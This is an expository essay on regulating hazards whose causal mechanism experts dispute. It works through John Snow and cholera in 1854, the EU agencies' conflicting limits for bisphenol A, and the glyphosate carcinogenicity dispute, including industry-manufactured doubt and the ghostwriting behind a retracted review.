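# Governing hazards whose causal mechanism experts dispute

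## Disputes over whether a hazard exists at all

Much regulation starts from a harm that everyone accepts. Experts agree that asbestos dust causes cancer, for example, but argue about how much dust is too much and what it costs to control. In other cases, qualified experts disagree about whether a substance or technology can cause a certain kind of damage at all. Those who say it cannot argue that the necessary chain of causes does not exist. Regulators still have to decide whether to act, but ordinary risk assessment estimates how often a harm occurs and how bad it is, which gives them little help with a harm that may not be possible.

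### Hazard, mechanism and harm

*The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, defined a hazard as the potential of a source to cause an adverse effect, and risk as the probability and severity of that effect when people or the environment are exposed to the source under defined conditions. Acid in a locked cupboard is a hazard that carries little risk. Under these definitions, assessors must accept or assume that a hazard exists before they can estimate its risk.

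A mechanism is the chain of causes by which a hazard would produce harm. Toxicologists call this chain a mode of action and reserve "mechanism of action" for a detailed molecular account of each step (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, written for the European Food Safety Authority). The looser sense is more useful to regulators, who rarely have the molecular account and often do not need it.

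The chain ends in an adverse outcome, such as disease, infertility or death. Between exposure and outcome there may be intermediate effects, which are measurable changes that may or may not lead to illness. If a liver produces more enzymes after a dose of a chemical, it may be adapting without any loss of function, or it may be in the early stages of injury. A blood test or tissue sample often won't show which. Hardy and colleagues point out that a marker of a chemical's effect does not necessarily distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Even a step that does belong to the chain may not be enough to cause harm. *New developments in the evolution and application of the WHO/IPCS framework* (Meek, Boobis and colleagues, 2013) defines a "key event" in a mode of action as an observable step that is necessary for the outcome but not always sufficient to cause it.

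### What anyone has observed

Disputes over whether a hazard exists vary widely in how much can be observed. In some, the harm is obvious but experts disagree about its cause. In Victorian London, for example, cholera killed people by the hundred while physicians disagreed about what caused it.

In other disputes, experts have observed an early step but disagree about whether it leads to harm. The current argument over bisphenol A, a chemical used to make plastics, is one example. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) recounts another, between two microscopists in 1854. In London, Arthur Hassall found swarms of tiny organisms called vibriones in every stool sample he examined from cholera patients. He concluded that the disease had created ideal conditions for them to breed, and that they did not cause it. In Florence, Filippo Pacini saw the same organisms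 that year and concluded that they did cause the disease. Pacini was right, but nothing either man could see through his microscope could have settled the question, because they disagreed only about whether the organisms caused cholera.

Sometimes nobody has observed any harm, and the case for the mechanism rests entirely on theory. For example, biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, which no one has yet built and whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. The claim that people could lose control of advanced AI systems also falls largely into this category.

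Toxicologists work backwards from an observed injury to its cause, and forwards from early biochemical changes to injuries that no one has yet seen. Meek and colleagues describe one framework that serves both purposes. Reasoning forwards is weaker. When they wrote, people proposing a pathway from its first molecular step had generally been unable to show that the early change and the final harm rise together with the dose, or to confirm by experiment that the early change causes anything. These two kinds of evidence are among the main supports for a mode of action inferred from a known injury.

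All of these disputes differ from surprises. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* uses "ignorance" only for harms that nobody had thought of, such as the hole in the ozone layer before 1974 or mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, before 1959. When experts dispute a mechanism, someone has at least described the harm and what might cause it, so a regulator can examine the proposed mechanism.

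### Doubt about existence and doubt about frequency

It is a mistake to treat a disputed mechanism as a very rare event by giving it a probability of, say, 1% and carrying on as usual. An example with round numbers shows why.

If each of 100 chemical plants has a 1% chance of failing this year, independently of the others, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The chance that none fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a disputed design flaw, which some experts think all the plants share and which would destroy every one of them. If the flaw has a 1% chance of being real, the expected number of failures is again 0.01 × 100 = 1.

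| | Independent failures | One shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

An analyst who reports only the expected loss will describe these two industries identically, even though the 1% means something different in each. With independent failures, it is a property of the plants, and an engineer could measure it by counting failures. With the shared flaw, it describes the state of the experts' knowledge, because the plants either have the flaw or don't, and no plant fails 1% of the time. Real hazards are seldom this clear-cut (a real mechanism might destroy thirty plants and spare seventy), but the more closely a case resembles the shared flaw, the less a regulator can rely on habits formed by dealing with independent failures.

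A possible shared flaw most undermines the habit of trusting a good safety record. If each of 100 plants had an independent 1% chance of failing each year, the odds of ten years without a failure would be about 1 in 23,000, and a regulator who saw such a record could safely conclude that the true rate is lower. But suppose the shared flaw causes damage only in an extreme frost, which has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. Even if the flaw is real, there is about a 60% chance of ten years without an accident. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, such a record lowers the chance that the flaw exists only from 1% to about 0.6%. Because one frost would test all the plants together, a thousand plant-years without an accident provide only as much evidence about the flaw as ten years at one plant. If an ordinary winter were enough to trigger the flaw,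 a single winter without an accident would nearly rule it out. It is therefore a mistake to rely on a record that does not cover the conditions under which the mechanism would act. The European Environment Agency warns against a common version of this mistake, which is to read "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm" when nobody has done the relevant research.

Insurance fails for a related reason. If plants fail independently, a fund that can pay for four of them will cover the year's losses more than 99 times in 100. If they share a flaw, the same fund has no claims to pay 99 times in 100 and a hundred claims at once the other time. Insuring more plants does not solve this. Another hundred independent plants would make the total loss more predictable in proportion to its size, but another hundred with the flaw would double the disaster. Spreading the risk works only across plants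 that lack the flaw, and identifying them requires understanding the mechanism.

Evidence also changes estimates differently in the two kinds of dispute. When experts disagree about how often a hazard causes accidents, each accident or quiet year shifts their estimates a little, and the estimates converge as data accumulate. If they disagree about whether the hazard exists, the estimated probability can stay near 1% for years, then jump close to 100% for every plant at once when an inspector cuts open a pipe and finds the flaw. A demonstration that the flaw is physically impossible would reduce it to zero just as fast. Regulators who plan to tighten the rules gradually as accidents accumulate may therefore never get gradual evidence to act on.

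### Cholera in London, 1854

Regulators do not have to wait until experts agree on a mechanism. Cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho on the night of 31 August 1854 and killed more than five hundred people within ten days. John Snow, a London physician, had argued since 1849 that people caught the disease by swallowing something. He wrote in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* that "morbid matter" entered the gut, multiplied there and passed out of the patient to cause fresh cases. Few leading doctors agreed. The scientific committee of the General Board of Health, the national health authority, attributed epidemics to an airborne ferment that turned filth in air or water into poison. The committee judged from the evidence as a whole that the pattern of cholera in London owed less to the water than to the air.

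Snow suspected the Broad Street pump, so he traced 83 of the first deaths and published the results in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* in 1855. He learned that 61 of the 73 people who had died in the pump's neighbourhood drank from it. The other ten had lived closer to another pump, but five of their families sent to Broad Street because they preferred the water, and three were children who went to school nearby. The low death tolls at two places in the outbreak area were equally strong evidence. Only five of the 535 inmates of a workhouse with its own well died of cholera. None of the more than seventy men at the Broad Street brewery died; they drank malt liquor, and the brewery also had a well.

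On the evening of 7 September, Snow presented this evidence to the parish Board of Guardians. The pump handle was removed the next day. The guardians needed only to accept that people who drank from this pump were dying and that people who did not were mostly spared. They could act without deciding whether cholera was a living thing, a chemical poison or a ferment. In a 1965 passage quoted by the European Environment Agency, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that what matters for prevention is whether changing some feature of the environment will change how often the harm occurs. The agency noted that after more than forty years of research, scientists still could not explain in detail why some smokers fall ill and others do not, yet cutting exposure to tobacco smoke as a whole had prevented disease.

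It is less certain than legend suggests that the guardians saved anyone. Snow thought it "impossible to decide" whether the well was still infectious when the handle came off. New attacks had already fallen from 143 on 1 September to 12 that day, and most residents of the worst streets had fled. The CDC, the US public health agency, nonetheless credits the removal with preventing further deaths. The guardians still made a good decision, given what anyone could have known on the evening they made it. The evidence pointed to one pump, there were others within reach, and the handle could go back on if Snow proved wrong.

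Goldstein observes in *John Snow, the Broad Street pump, and the precautionary principle* that many advocates of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection, have adopted the story. It supports their case only in part, because Snow had deaths to trace, whereas a regulator facing a purely theoretical harm has no cases to investigate. The guardians also relied on theory more than they may have realized. In *Changing images of John Snow in the history of epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke (2001) stresses that Snow was convinced that water spread cholera well before the Broad Street outbreak. That theory guided his investigation and gave him a reason to visit a brewery that the outbreak had spared.

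John Sutherland, the Board of Health's chief inspector, thought the quarrel over mechanism had little practical importance, because both sides considered foul water dangerous and would clean it up. Paneth and colleagues disagree, and the record supports them. Officials spent heavily on spreading lime over the streets of Soho to counter vapours that had nothing to do with the outbreak. Because they ruled out contagion, they did not arrange to isolate patients or make nursing safer. A measure based on the wrong mechanism can also worsen the hazard, and the same theory had already led to such measures. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts that in the 1840s and 1850s towns banned cesspits for a time and channelled their refuse straight into rivers. London drew drinking water from the Thames, and Vandenbroucke cites a Dutch writer of the early twentieth century who suspected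 that the reformers had prolonged the epidemic they were fighting.

The other loss, which is harder to see at the time, is that without a mechanism nobody can tell how far a finding extends. Almost everyone thought the Broad Street water pure, and Snow found that it contained less visible impurity than water from some other pumps in the parish that spread no cholera. An official who concluded from the outbreak that dirty water kills would have closed the wrong pumps in the next one. Under Snow's mechanism, the danger lay in water that had received the waste of cholera patients, however clear it looked and wherever someone carried it. This explained the death of a widow in Hampstead, who lived miles from the outbreak and breathed good air, but had a bottle of Broad Street water brought to her by cart because she liked the taste. The mechanism also implied a leak into the well, which the superintendent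 of works could not find when he opened it. The following spring, parish investigators found the likely source, a cesspool a few inches from the well's decayed lining, at a house where a baby had died of what was probably cholera. General acceptance took longer. A fresh epidemic in 1866 persuaded many in Britain, and Robert Koch identified the bacillus in 1883, a quarter of a century after Snow's death.

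A regulator who cannot wait for experts to agree first identifies the step in the causal chain that they dispute, checks that the dispute is scientific, and asks them for probabilities and their reasons. The regulator then finds out what the law allows while experts disagree and settles on a rule for deciding. The regulator uses that rule to choose measures and revises them as evidence comes in.

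## Finding the step in the causal chain that experts dispute

Experts who disagree about whether a hazard exists usually agree about most of the causal chain behind it. A regulator can find the step they dispute by writing out each step that leads to the claimed harm. For a chemical, the steps are exposure, a first biological change, a measurable intermediate effect, and an adverse outcome. Because most of the evidence comes from animals, the regulator also has to ask whether people would respond the same way.

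The regulator then marks each link as agreed, disputed or untested. A link is disputed if qualified experts have looked at the same evidence and drawn opposite conclusions, and untested if nobody has done the relevant study. An experiment may settle an untested link fairly quickly, but it may not settle a disputed one, because the two sides can disagree about what the experiment would have to show.

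A hypothetical example shows why it helps to know which link is weakest. Suppose a causal chain has four links. A regulator gives each of the first three a 95% chance of being real, provided the links before it are, but gives the last only 30%. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about 26%. Proving the first three links would raise this only to 30%, while settling the last would move it to about 86% or to zero. If exposure is one of the first three links, an agency that funds another exposure survey because it knows how to measure exposure will learn almost nothing about whether the hazard exists.

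### The mode-of-action framework

Toxicologists have a standard way of finding the disputed step for chemicals. The World Health Organization's International Programme on Chemical Safety (WHO/IPCS) developed it, and Meek and colleagues updated it. Assessors ask whether there are enough data to propose a mode of action for the harm with acceptable confidence, and whether that mode of action would operate in people at the doses they encounter.

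To answer the first question, assessors apply a modified version of the considerations that Austin Bradford Hill proposed for judging whether an association in a population is causal. They begin with dose and timing, because a step cannot cause the harm if it appears only after the harm does, or only at higher doses than the harm does. They then check for consistency, which means that the step and the harm should rise and fall together across studies. They also check for "specificity", which here means that the harm should stop if experimenters block or reverse the step. Finally, they ask whether the proposed chain fits what biologists already know.

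Meek and colleagues want assessors to compare all the reasonably plausible modes of action and pay particular attention to results that do not fit. For example, a chemical might cause tumours by damaging DNA directly, or by killing cells so that the tissue has to regrow, with mutations arising during the regrowth. Tumours would appear in either case, so assessors need evidence about whether mutations come before or after the cell death to distinguish the two explanations.

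For the second question, assessors draw up a table with a row for each key event and separate columns for animals and people. Meek and colleagues give the example of cacodylic acid, an arsenic compound that causes bladder tumours in rats. The rat's body converts it into a much more toxic form, which collects in the urine and kills cells in the bladder lining. There is considerable evidence for this conversion in rats but limited evidence in people, whose urine seems to contain less of the toxic form. An assessor who asked only whether cacodylic acid causes cancer would miss this difference, and would not know that the most useful next step is to measure the toxic form in human urine.

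Occasionally a single link in the causal chain shows whether a finding in animals applies to people. D-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats through a protein called α2u-globulin. People have neither this protein nor anything that does the same job, so they cannot get tumours by this route. When nobody has tested whether animals and people differ, assessors generally use a default assumption, such as that a chemical will harm the same organ in both.

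Showing that one step in a causal chain does not occur also rules out only that chain. The same chemical may do harm by another route, and each route needs its own chain.

### How one mouse study produced a limit of 0.2 nanograms

Bisphenol A is a good test of the method because European agencies have published their disagreements about it in unusual detail. Manufacturers use the chemical to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins that line food cans, and small amounts pass into food. The agencies don't dispute that high doses damage reproduction in laboratory animals, but they disagree about whether very low doses harm the immune system.

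The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets tolerable daily intakes, the amounts of a substance that a person can swallow every day for life without a health risk. In 2015 it set a provisional limit for bisphenol A of 4,000 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. In 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. All doses below are daily amounts per kilogram of body weight.

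The new limit rests on a 2016 experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*. Luo's team put bisphenol A in the drinking water of pregnant mice, at doses equivalent to 475, 4,750 and 47,500 ng, from the start of pregnancy until the pups were three weeks old. They took cells from the pups' spleens at three and six weeks and measured the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell that helps fight fungal infections and plays a part in some inflammatory diseases. In female pups, the share was about 1.2% without bisphenol A, 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. The lowest dose had no clear effect.

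Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, turned this result into EFSA's limit. From the mouse data they calculated a cautious estimate, 530 ng, of the dose that raises the share of Th17 cells by 40%. At a given dose, much less bisphenol A circulates in a mouse's blood than in a person's, so they multiplied by 0.0155 to find the equivalent human dose. They then divided by a safety factor of 50:

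530 × 0.0155 ≈ 8.2 ng

8.2 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.16 ng, which they rounded to 0.2 ng

The usual factor to allow for the remaining differences between mice and people, and among people themselves, would have been 25. The panel doubled it to 50 because its experts estimated a 57–73% probability that some other effect of bisphenol A starts at an even lower dose.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) refused to use the Th17 result. BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023) starts from two studies of adult rats whose sperm counts fell after they swallowed the chemical. One study gave a cautious estimate of 26,000 ng for the dose at which the effect begins to matter. In the other, 50,000 ng had no effect. BfR combined each figure with ranges for the sources of uncertainty, such as the conversion from rats to people, to get a range of possible limits. It then averaged the bottom ends of the two ranges, 140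 and 200 ng, and rounded the result to 200 ng. That is a thousand times EFSA's limit but only a twentieth of the 2015 limit.

The choice between these limits matters a great deal for ordinary diets. EFSA estimates, mainly from 2008 to 2012 data, that adults consume 100 to 400 ng from food and children up to about 900 ng. Dividing these intakes by each limit gives the following multiples.

| Limit | Set by | Based on | Adults' intake ÷ limit | Highest children's intake ÷ limit |
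|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ng | EFSA, 2006 | Body and organ weights in rats and mice | 0.002–0.008 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 ng | EFSA, 2015 | Kidney changes in mice | 0.025–0.1 | 0.2 |
| 200 ng | BfR, 2023 | Sperm counts in rats | 0.5–2 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 ng | EFSA, 2023 | Th17 cells in mice | 500–2,000 | 4,500 |

If BfR is right, the most exposed adults needed to halve their intake of bisphenol A, and the most exposed children needed to cut theirs by more than three-quarters. They may already have done so. BfR notes that urine samples suggested lower intakes than these estimates, and that exposure has probably fallen since 2012 as governments have restricted the chemical. It declined to say whether bisphenol A poses a risk to consumers until newer data are available. If EFSA is right, the age of the data hardly matters, because even a tenfold fall in intake would leave everyone far above the limit.

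### What EFSA and the European Medicines Agency disagree about

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which deals with bisphenol A because traces can leach into drugs from their packaging, also rejected EFSA's limit. EU law requires EU agencies that reach different scientific conclusions to try to resolve the difference. If they can't, they must give the European Commission a joint document that sets out the contentious issues and the uncertainties in the data, and make it public. EFSA and EMA met in November 2022 and failed to agree, so they wrote a joint document.

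The eight-page document shows where the agencies disagree more clearly than their separate arguments do. EMA (2023) accepts that Th17 counts rose in the mice. Both agencies are willing in principle to base a limit on an intermediate effect, and both require a causal link between that effect and a disease. They disagree about what evidence is enough to show the link. EMA wants direct evidence from the studies themselves that the intermediate effect is a step towards the disease. EFSA is prepared to establish the link by combining many studies, even if no single study traces the whole causal chain. They had the same disagreement over the next most sensitive effect, a drop in the number of egg follicles in mouse ovaries, which EFSA took as a sign of harm to fertility and EMA did not.

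EMA objected that Th17 cells do not cause allergies that involve IgE antibodies, but EFSA had not claimed that they do. EFSA agreed, and pointed to inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis, multiple sclerosis and one form of asthma. It noted that drugs that block Th17-linked signals work against chronic inflammation of the body's linings, though their effect on internal organs is less clear. BfR emphasises that such drugs have failed in trials against several other diseases, and that a high Th17 count may accompany an illness without causing it. EFSA and BfR are describing different diseases, so both can be right. But the drug trials provide little evidence about bisphenol A, because they show that suppressing this part of the immune system can relieve an existing disease, while a regulator needs to know whether a rise in Th17 cells like the one in Luo's mice can start one.

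EFSA's panel was less certain about harm to people than its limit might suggest. Lambré and colleagues rated effects on this part of the immune system as "likely" based on animal studies, but rated a link between bisphenol A and asthma or allergy only "as likely as not" based on studies of people.

Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues (2023), in *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, defend EFSA's approach by comparing it with ordinary medicine. Doctors treat a diabetic patient's high blood sugar without waiting for eye damage, because they know that one leads to the other. Zoeller and colleagues argue that waiting for the final disease costs society billions of euros a year and worsens people's quality of life. This is a good argument for acting on intermediate effects in general, but it does not show that Th17 cells are like blood sugar, which is what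 EMA doubts. Nobody has followed a mouse or a person from bisphenol A through a rise in Th17 cells to a disease, the way doctors have followed many people from high blood sugar to eye damage.

### The rats that did not fall ill

The critics' main evidence comes from CLARITY-BPA, a large US government research programme. In its core study, researchers gave rats bisphenol A daily from the womb until age two. They tested for more than 530 possible immune effects, by BfR's count, and found no harmful ones. The highest dose was 25 million ng, or 125 million times EFSA's new limit.

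EFSA replied that nobody in the programme had counted Th17 cells in mice. Zoeller and colleagues make the same point. They add that hormones can have effects at low doses that disappear at high ones, so finding no harm at a very high dose is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They also note that academic laboratories working with tissue from the same programme reported changes in several organs at the lowest dose, although these were not the immune changes at issue.

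The rat study tested the two ends of the causal chain, exposure and harm, but not the steps between them. Its result suggests that the chain breaks somewhere in healthy rats, but not where. Bisphenol A may not raise Th17 counts in rats, or it may raise them harmlessly. EFSA's reply is therefore correct but weaker than it seems, because a regulator who wants to prevent illness has little reason to care about a cell count in rats that stayed well. To defend its causal chain, EFSA has to argue that mice are a better guide to people than rats are, or that the harm appears only in bodies already under strain. BfR itself provides some support for the second argument, reporting that bisphenol A worsened inflammation in mice that researchers had already made allergic.

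Leist and colleagues, writing as the food safety commission of the German Research Foundation, sided with the critics in 2024 and also questioned other links in the chain. Nobody knows how bisphenol A would raise the number of Th17 cells. It can act through several known receptors, but researchers have not tested whether any of them is involved. Luo's team did not measure how much bisphenol A reached the pups, and the raw data are unavailable. The mice ate a standard feed of unstated composition, and such feeds usually contain soy, whose oestrogen-like compounds can themselves affect Th17 cells. BfR adds that the mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which probably exposed them to extra bisphenol A.

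These flaws weaken different parts of the argument. Feed and cages would presumably have affected the untreated mice too, so they cannot easily explain why the count rose with the dose. But they make the true dose uncertain, so any limit calculated from it is uncertain too.

The commission's most basic objection was that nobody had independently confirmed the result. But EFSA had said in the joint document a year earlier that more recent mouse studies had found the effect at similar doses, and EMA did not dispute this. BfR's reviewers also found several such studies but thought them unreliable because the size of the effect and the dose that produced it varied too much. A fair record of the chain in 2024 would look something like this.

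| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People swallow bisphenol A with their food | Agreed | The amount is uncertain, because the estimates are old |
| The chemical sets off a first change in the body that acts on Th17 cells | Untested | Nobody has shown which receptor, if any, is responsible |
| The share of Th17 cells rises in mice | Mostly agreed | EFSA and EMA accept it; the German commission wants an independent repeat |
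| The rise leads to disease | Disputed | EFSA infers it from many studies; EMA, BfR and the commission want direct evidence |
| The same would happen in people | Disputed | Researchers have tested for the effect in no animal except mice |

### A second dispute, over the arithmetic

The agencies also disagree about how to convert a mouse dose into a human one. EFSA's factor of 0.0155 comes from a study that, according to BfR, measured bisphenol A in the blood of only one or two mice at a time and stopped after an hour. BfR preferred studies that tracked blood levels for 24 hours and arrived at a median factor of 0.56. In BfR's view, EFSA's choice of factor alone made its limit 10 to 100 times too low.

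A regulator can check how much the conversion factor matters by putting BfR's factor into EFSA's calculation and changing nothing else: 530 × 0.56 ÷ 50 ≈ 6 ng. This is 36 times higher than the figure EFSA obtained, so the conversion factor explains a large part of the gap between the two agencies. But adults who swallow 100 to 400 ng a day would still exceed a limit of 6 ng by about 17 to 67 times. On these exposure estimates, EFSA's conclusion that ordinary diets are a health concern would hold even if BfR were completely right about conversion. If the rise in Th17 cells turned out to be harmless, however, EFSA would have to base a low limit on some other effect, and its next candidate, the follicle counts, depends on a disputed link of the same kind.

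### The ban

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190*, adopted on 19 December 2024, bans bisphenol A from materials that touch food. The two recitals that justify the ban rely on EFSA's limit and do not mention EMA's or BfR's objections. The Commission also said it chose a ban over a stricter limit on how much of the chemical may pass into food because no laboratory method could reliably measure the tiny amounts that EFSA's figure would allow. This reason also depends on the disputed link, since a limit derived from BfR's figure would be a thousand times higher and much easier to check.

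The Commission made exceptions for uses where it saw no good substitute, such as in filters that remove bacteria from dairy products and in coatings for tanks that hold more than 1,000 litres. Most manufacturers had 18 months to switch.

The ban had not changed by late 2026, apart from a correction to transition dates and paperwork (European Commission, 2026). The main deadline passed on 20 July 2026, but the Commission has allowed until 2028 or 2029 for some uses that are technically harder to replace. In November 2026, Trautwein told German readers in *EU beschließt drastisches Verbot* which bottles and storage boxes would disappear from shops from 2027. The two agencies' limits still appear to differ a thousandfold.

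The EU has since tightened its rules for such disputes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) requires EFSA and any body it disagrees with to explain in their public report why they differ, including differences of method. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the criteria for a hazard class, the Commission can now ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose a classification. That power might not have helped with bisphenol A, because BfR is a national agency and EMA disagreed with EFSA about the evidence for a daily limit, not about a hazard classification.

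### Arguing about the number

People most often get this step wrong by arguing about the final number when their dispute is about one link in the chain. This is an easy mistake to make with bisphenol A. Leist and colleagues point out that the limits agencies have proposed since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000, which covers much of the range from highly toxic substances to nearly harmless ones. A compromise between EFSA's limit and BfR's would be wrong on either agency's view of the science, however tempting such a wide range makes it. If a committee split the difference at about 100 ng, its limit would be 500 times too high if EFSA is right, and would halve the permitted intake for no reason if BfR is right.

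EMA made a version of this mistake. It observed that Europeans have far more bisphenol A in their urine than people who kept to the new limit would have, and took this as a further reason to doubt that such low concentrations matter. But widespread exposure above a limit is evidence against the limit only if a comparison of heavily and lightly exposed people finds no difference in how often they fall ill, which would be a test of the link to disease.

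Leist and colleagues propose a more useful experiment, which would repeat Luo's study with higher doses added to see whether the Th17 count keeps rising and whether the same mice develop inflammation. If inflammation appeared as the count rose, EMA would have much of the direct evidence it asked for. If the count rose and the mice stayed well, EFSA would find its limit much harder to defend. Neither result would show whether people respond as mice do. Most European agencies, however, can only evaluate studies that others have published or submitted, and the commission wants them to have the authority to order a new one when existing evidence conflicts this badly.

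## Checking whether the dispute is scientific

Experts can seem to disagree about a causal link when they don't. They may be answering different questions, in which case both sides can be right, or a company may have paid for one side of the argument. A regulator can check for this by asking whether the two sides address the same question, whether they use the same evidence, and what result each would accept as refutation. It can also check who pays the experts, whether the dissenters study the disputed link, and what share of the researchers who study it agree with them.

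Each of these checks can mislead. For example, in the dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weed killer Roundup, the agencies involved had different remits, and Monsanto, which developed Roundup, secretly wrote about its own product. Yet a real scientific disagreement remains.

### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

The best-documented case of a deliberately created dispute comes from cigarette makers. "Doubt is our product," someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, uses the industry's internal papers to show that companies worked for decades to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Prolonging the scientific argument served them as well as winning it would have.

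Tobacco companies also paid for real research. The historian Allan Brandt recounts in *The Cigarette Century* (2007) that the industry's research committee gave grants to respectable scientists, largely for work on cancer in general that was unlikely to show whether cigarettes caused it. A regulator who checked only that the industry's scientists were qualified and published would have found no problem. Asking whether they worked on the disputed link would have revealed more.

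### Whether the two sides answer the same question

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It rated the evidence of cancer as limited in people and sufficient in animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA and causes oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can injure cells. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion in 2017.

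EPA's web page *Glyphosate*, updated in August 2026, attributes the agency's disagreement with IARC partly to scope. IARC asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while EPA considers the exposures it expects in real life. If scope were the whole explanation, the dispute would not be scientific, and a regulator could accept both findings.

But EFSA's conclusion was about the hazard itself. The European Chemicals Agency, which EPA lists among the bodies that agree with it, classifies chemicals by hazard, regardless of people's exposure. In 2017 it decided that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, which was the opposite of IARC's answer to almost the same question. Agencies' remits nearly always differ slightly, so it is easy to use those differences to explain away a real disagreement.

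A more important difference in the question is that European regulators assess glyphosate mainly as a pure substance, whereas IARC also considered the products that farmers spray, which contain surfactants to help the chemical get into leaves. A product could damage DNA even if pure glyphosate does not. Neeley (2026) reports in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that EPA's next assessment will cover exposure to these products.

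### Whether they use the same evidence

IARC considers only publicly available evidence. Regulators also receive unpublished studies from manufacturers, who must test a pesticide before selling it. In a 2019 paper in *Environmental Sciences Europe*, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the studies of DNA damage that IARC and EPA had listed. EPA relied mostly on manufacturers' studies, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found some. Benbrook has testified for people suing Monsanto, but anyone can check his count against the agencies' own tables.

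Neither collection is neutral, because manufacturers would rather not find damage and journals are more inclined to publish papers that report an effect than papers that don't. However, manufacturers' studies follow standard protocols, and regulators can inspect their raw data. The two collections also differ in what the researchers tested. Many of the published studies used commercial products, and EFSA suggested that the other ingredients in these products might explain some of the positive results.

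The agencies disagreed more about what oxidative stress means than about whether it occurs. Germany's BfR, which prepared the first draft of the European assessment, argued that oxidative stress alone was not enough to infer cancer. IARC treated it as one of several characteristics that carcinogens share, and so as support for the tumour findings. The dispute resembles the one between EFSA and EMA over bisphenol A, except that here EFSA's side refused to infer illness from an intermediate effect.

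The argument would continue even if everyone had the same studies. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review that found no evidence in 14 long-term rodent studies that glyphosate causes cancer. In an expert report for litigation, the toxicologist Portier (2021) analysed 13 rodent studies and tabulated the tumours that became significantly more common as the dose rose.

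A Monsanto experiment from 1983 shows how this can happen. Researchers fed male mice glyphosate for two years, and pathologists later re-examined the kidneys. They arrived at these counts:

| Share of feed that was glyphosate | Mice | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1 |
| 3% | 50 | 3 |

IARC tested whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. If glyphosate had no effect, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% cut-off. European assessors gave more weight to comparing each dosed group with the untreated mice. Four mice in the top-dose and untreated groups combined had tumours, and if glyphosate had no effect, at least three of them would be in the top-dose group about 32% of the time. Both calculations are correct. The trend test uses all four groups and detects small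 effects better, but here it depends heavily on three mice that ate a very large dose. A regulator who asked only whether both sides had read the same study would miss their disagreement about how to analyse it.

### What would change their minds

People who believe that glyphosate causes cancer, and people who don't, should be able to describe a result that would count heavily against their view. A long-term rat study from Italy's Ramazzini Institute could have provided such a result. The institute reported in 2025 that several kinds of tumour became more common in rats exposed from before birth, at doses that included the daily intake the EU considers safe. EPA has promised to assess the study by the same criteria as any other. In the blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, the sceptic Health Nerd (2026) calls the increases inconsistent and notes that they appeared mostly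 at the highest dose.

The sceptic may be right, but objections are easier to find once the tumour counts are known. A regulator would learn more by asking both sides, before such a study begins, to commit to the strain of rat, the doses, the statistical test and the size of increase in tumours that would matter.

This check can be unfair to honest scientists, because someone who has weighed dozens of imperfect studies may not be able to name one result that would overturn the conclusion. But a hired sceptic can always name an experiment that nobody will run, such as a trial that exposes people to a suspected carcinogen for twenty years. A fairer question is what feasible result would noticeably shift an expert's view, and in which direction.

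### Who pays

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that found no health risk to people from glyphosate. In 2015 a Monsanto employee suggested in an email that the company save money on a new paper by writing parts of it itself, so that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe* quotes the email.

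The email became public through lawsuits in 2017, and the journal retracted the review in November 2025. The editor, Martin van den Berg, cited possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto and uncertainty about which parts its employees wrote (Nestle, 2026). He also objected that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other long-term studies that existed at the time, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

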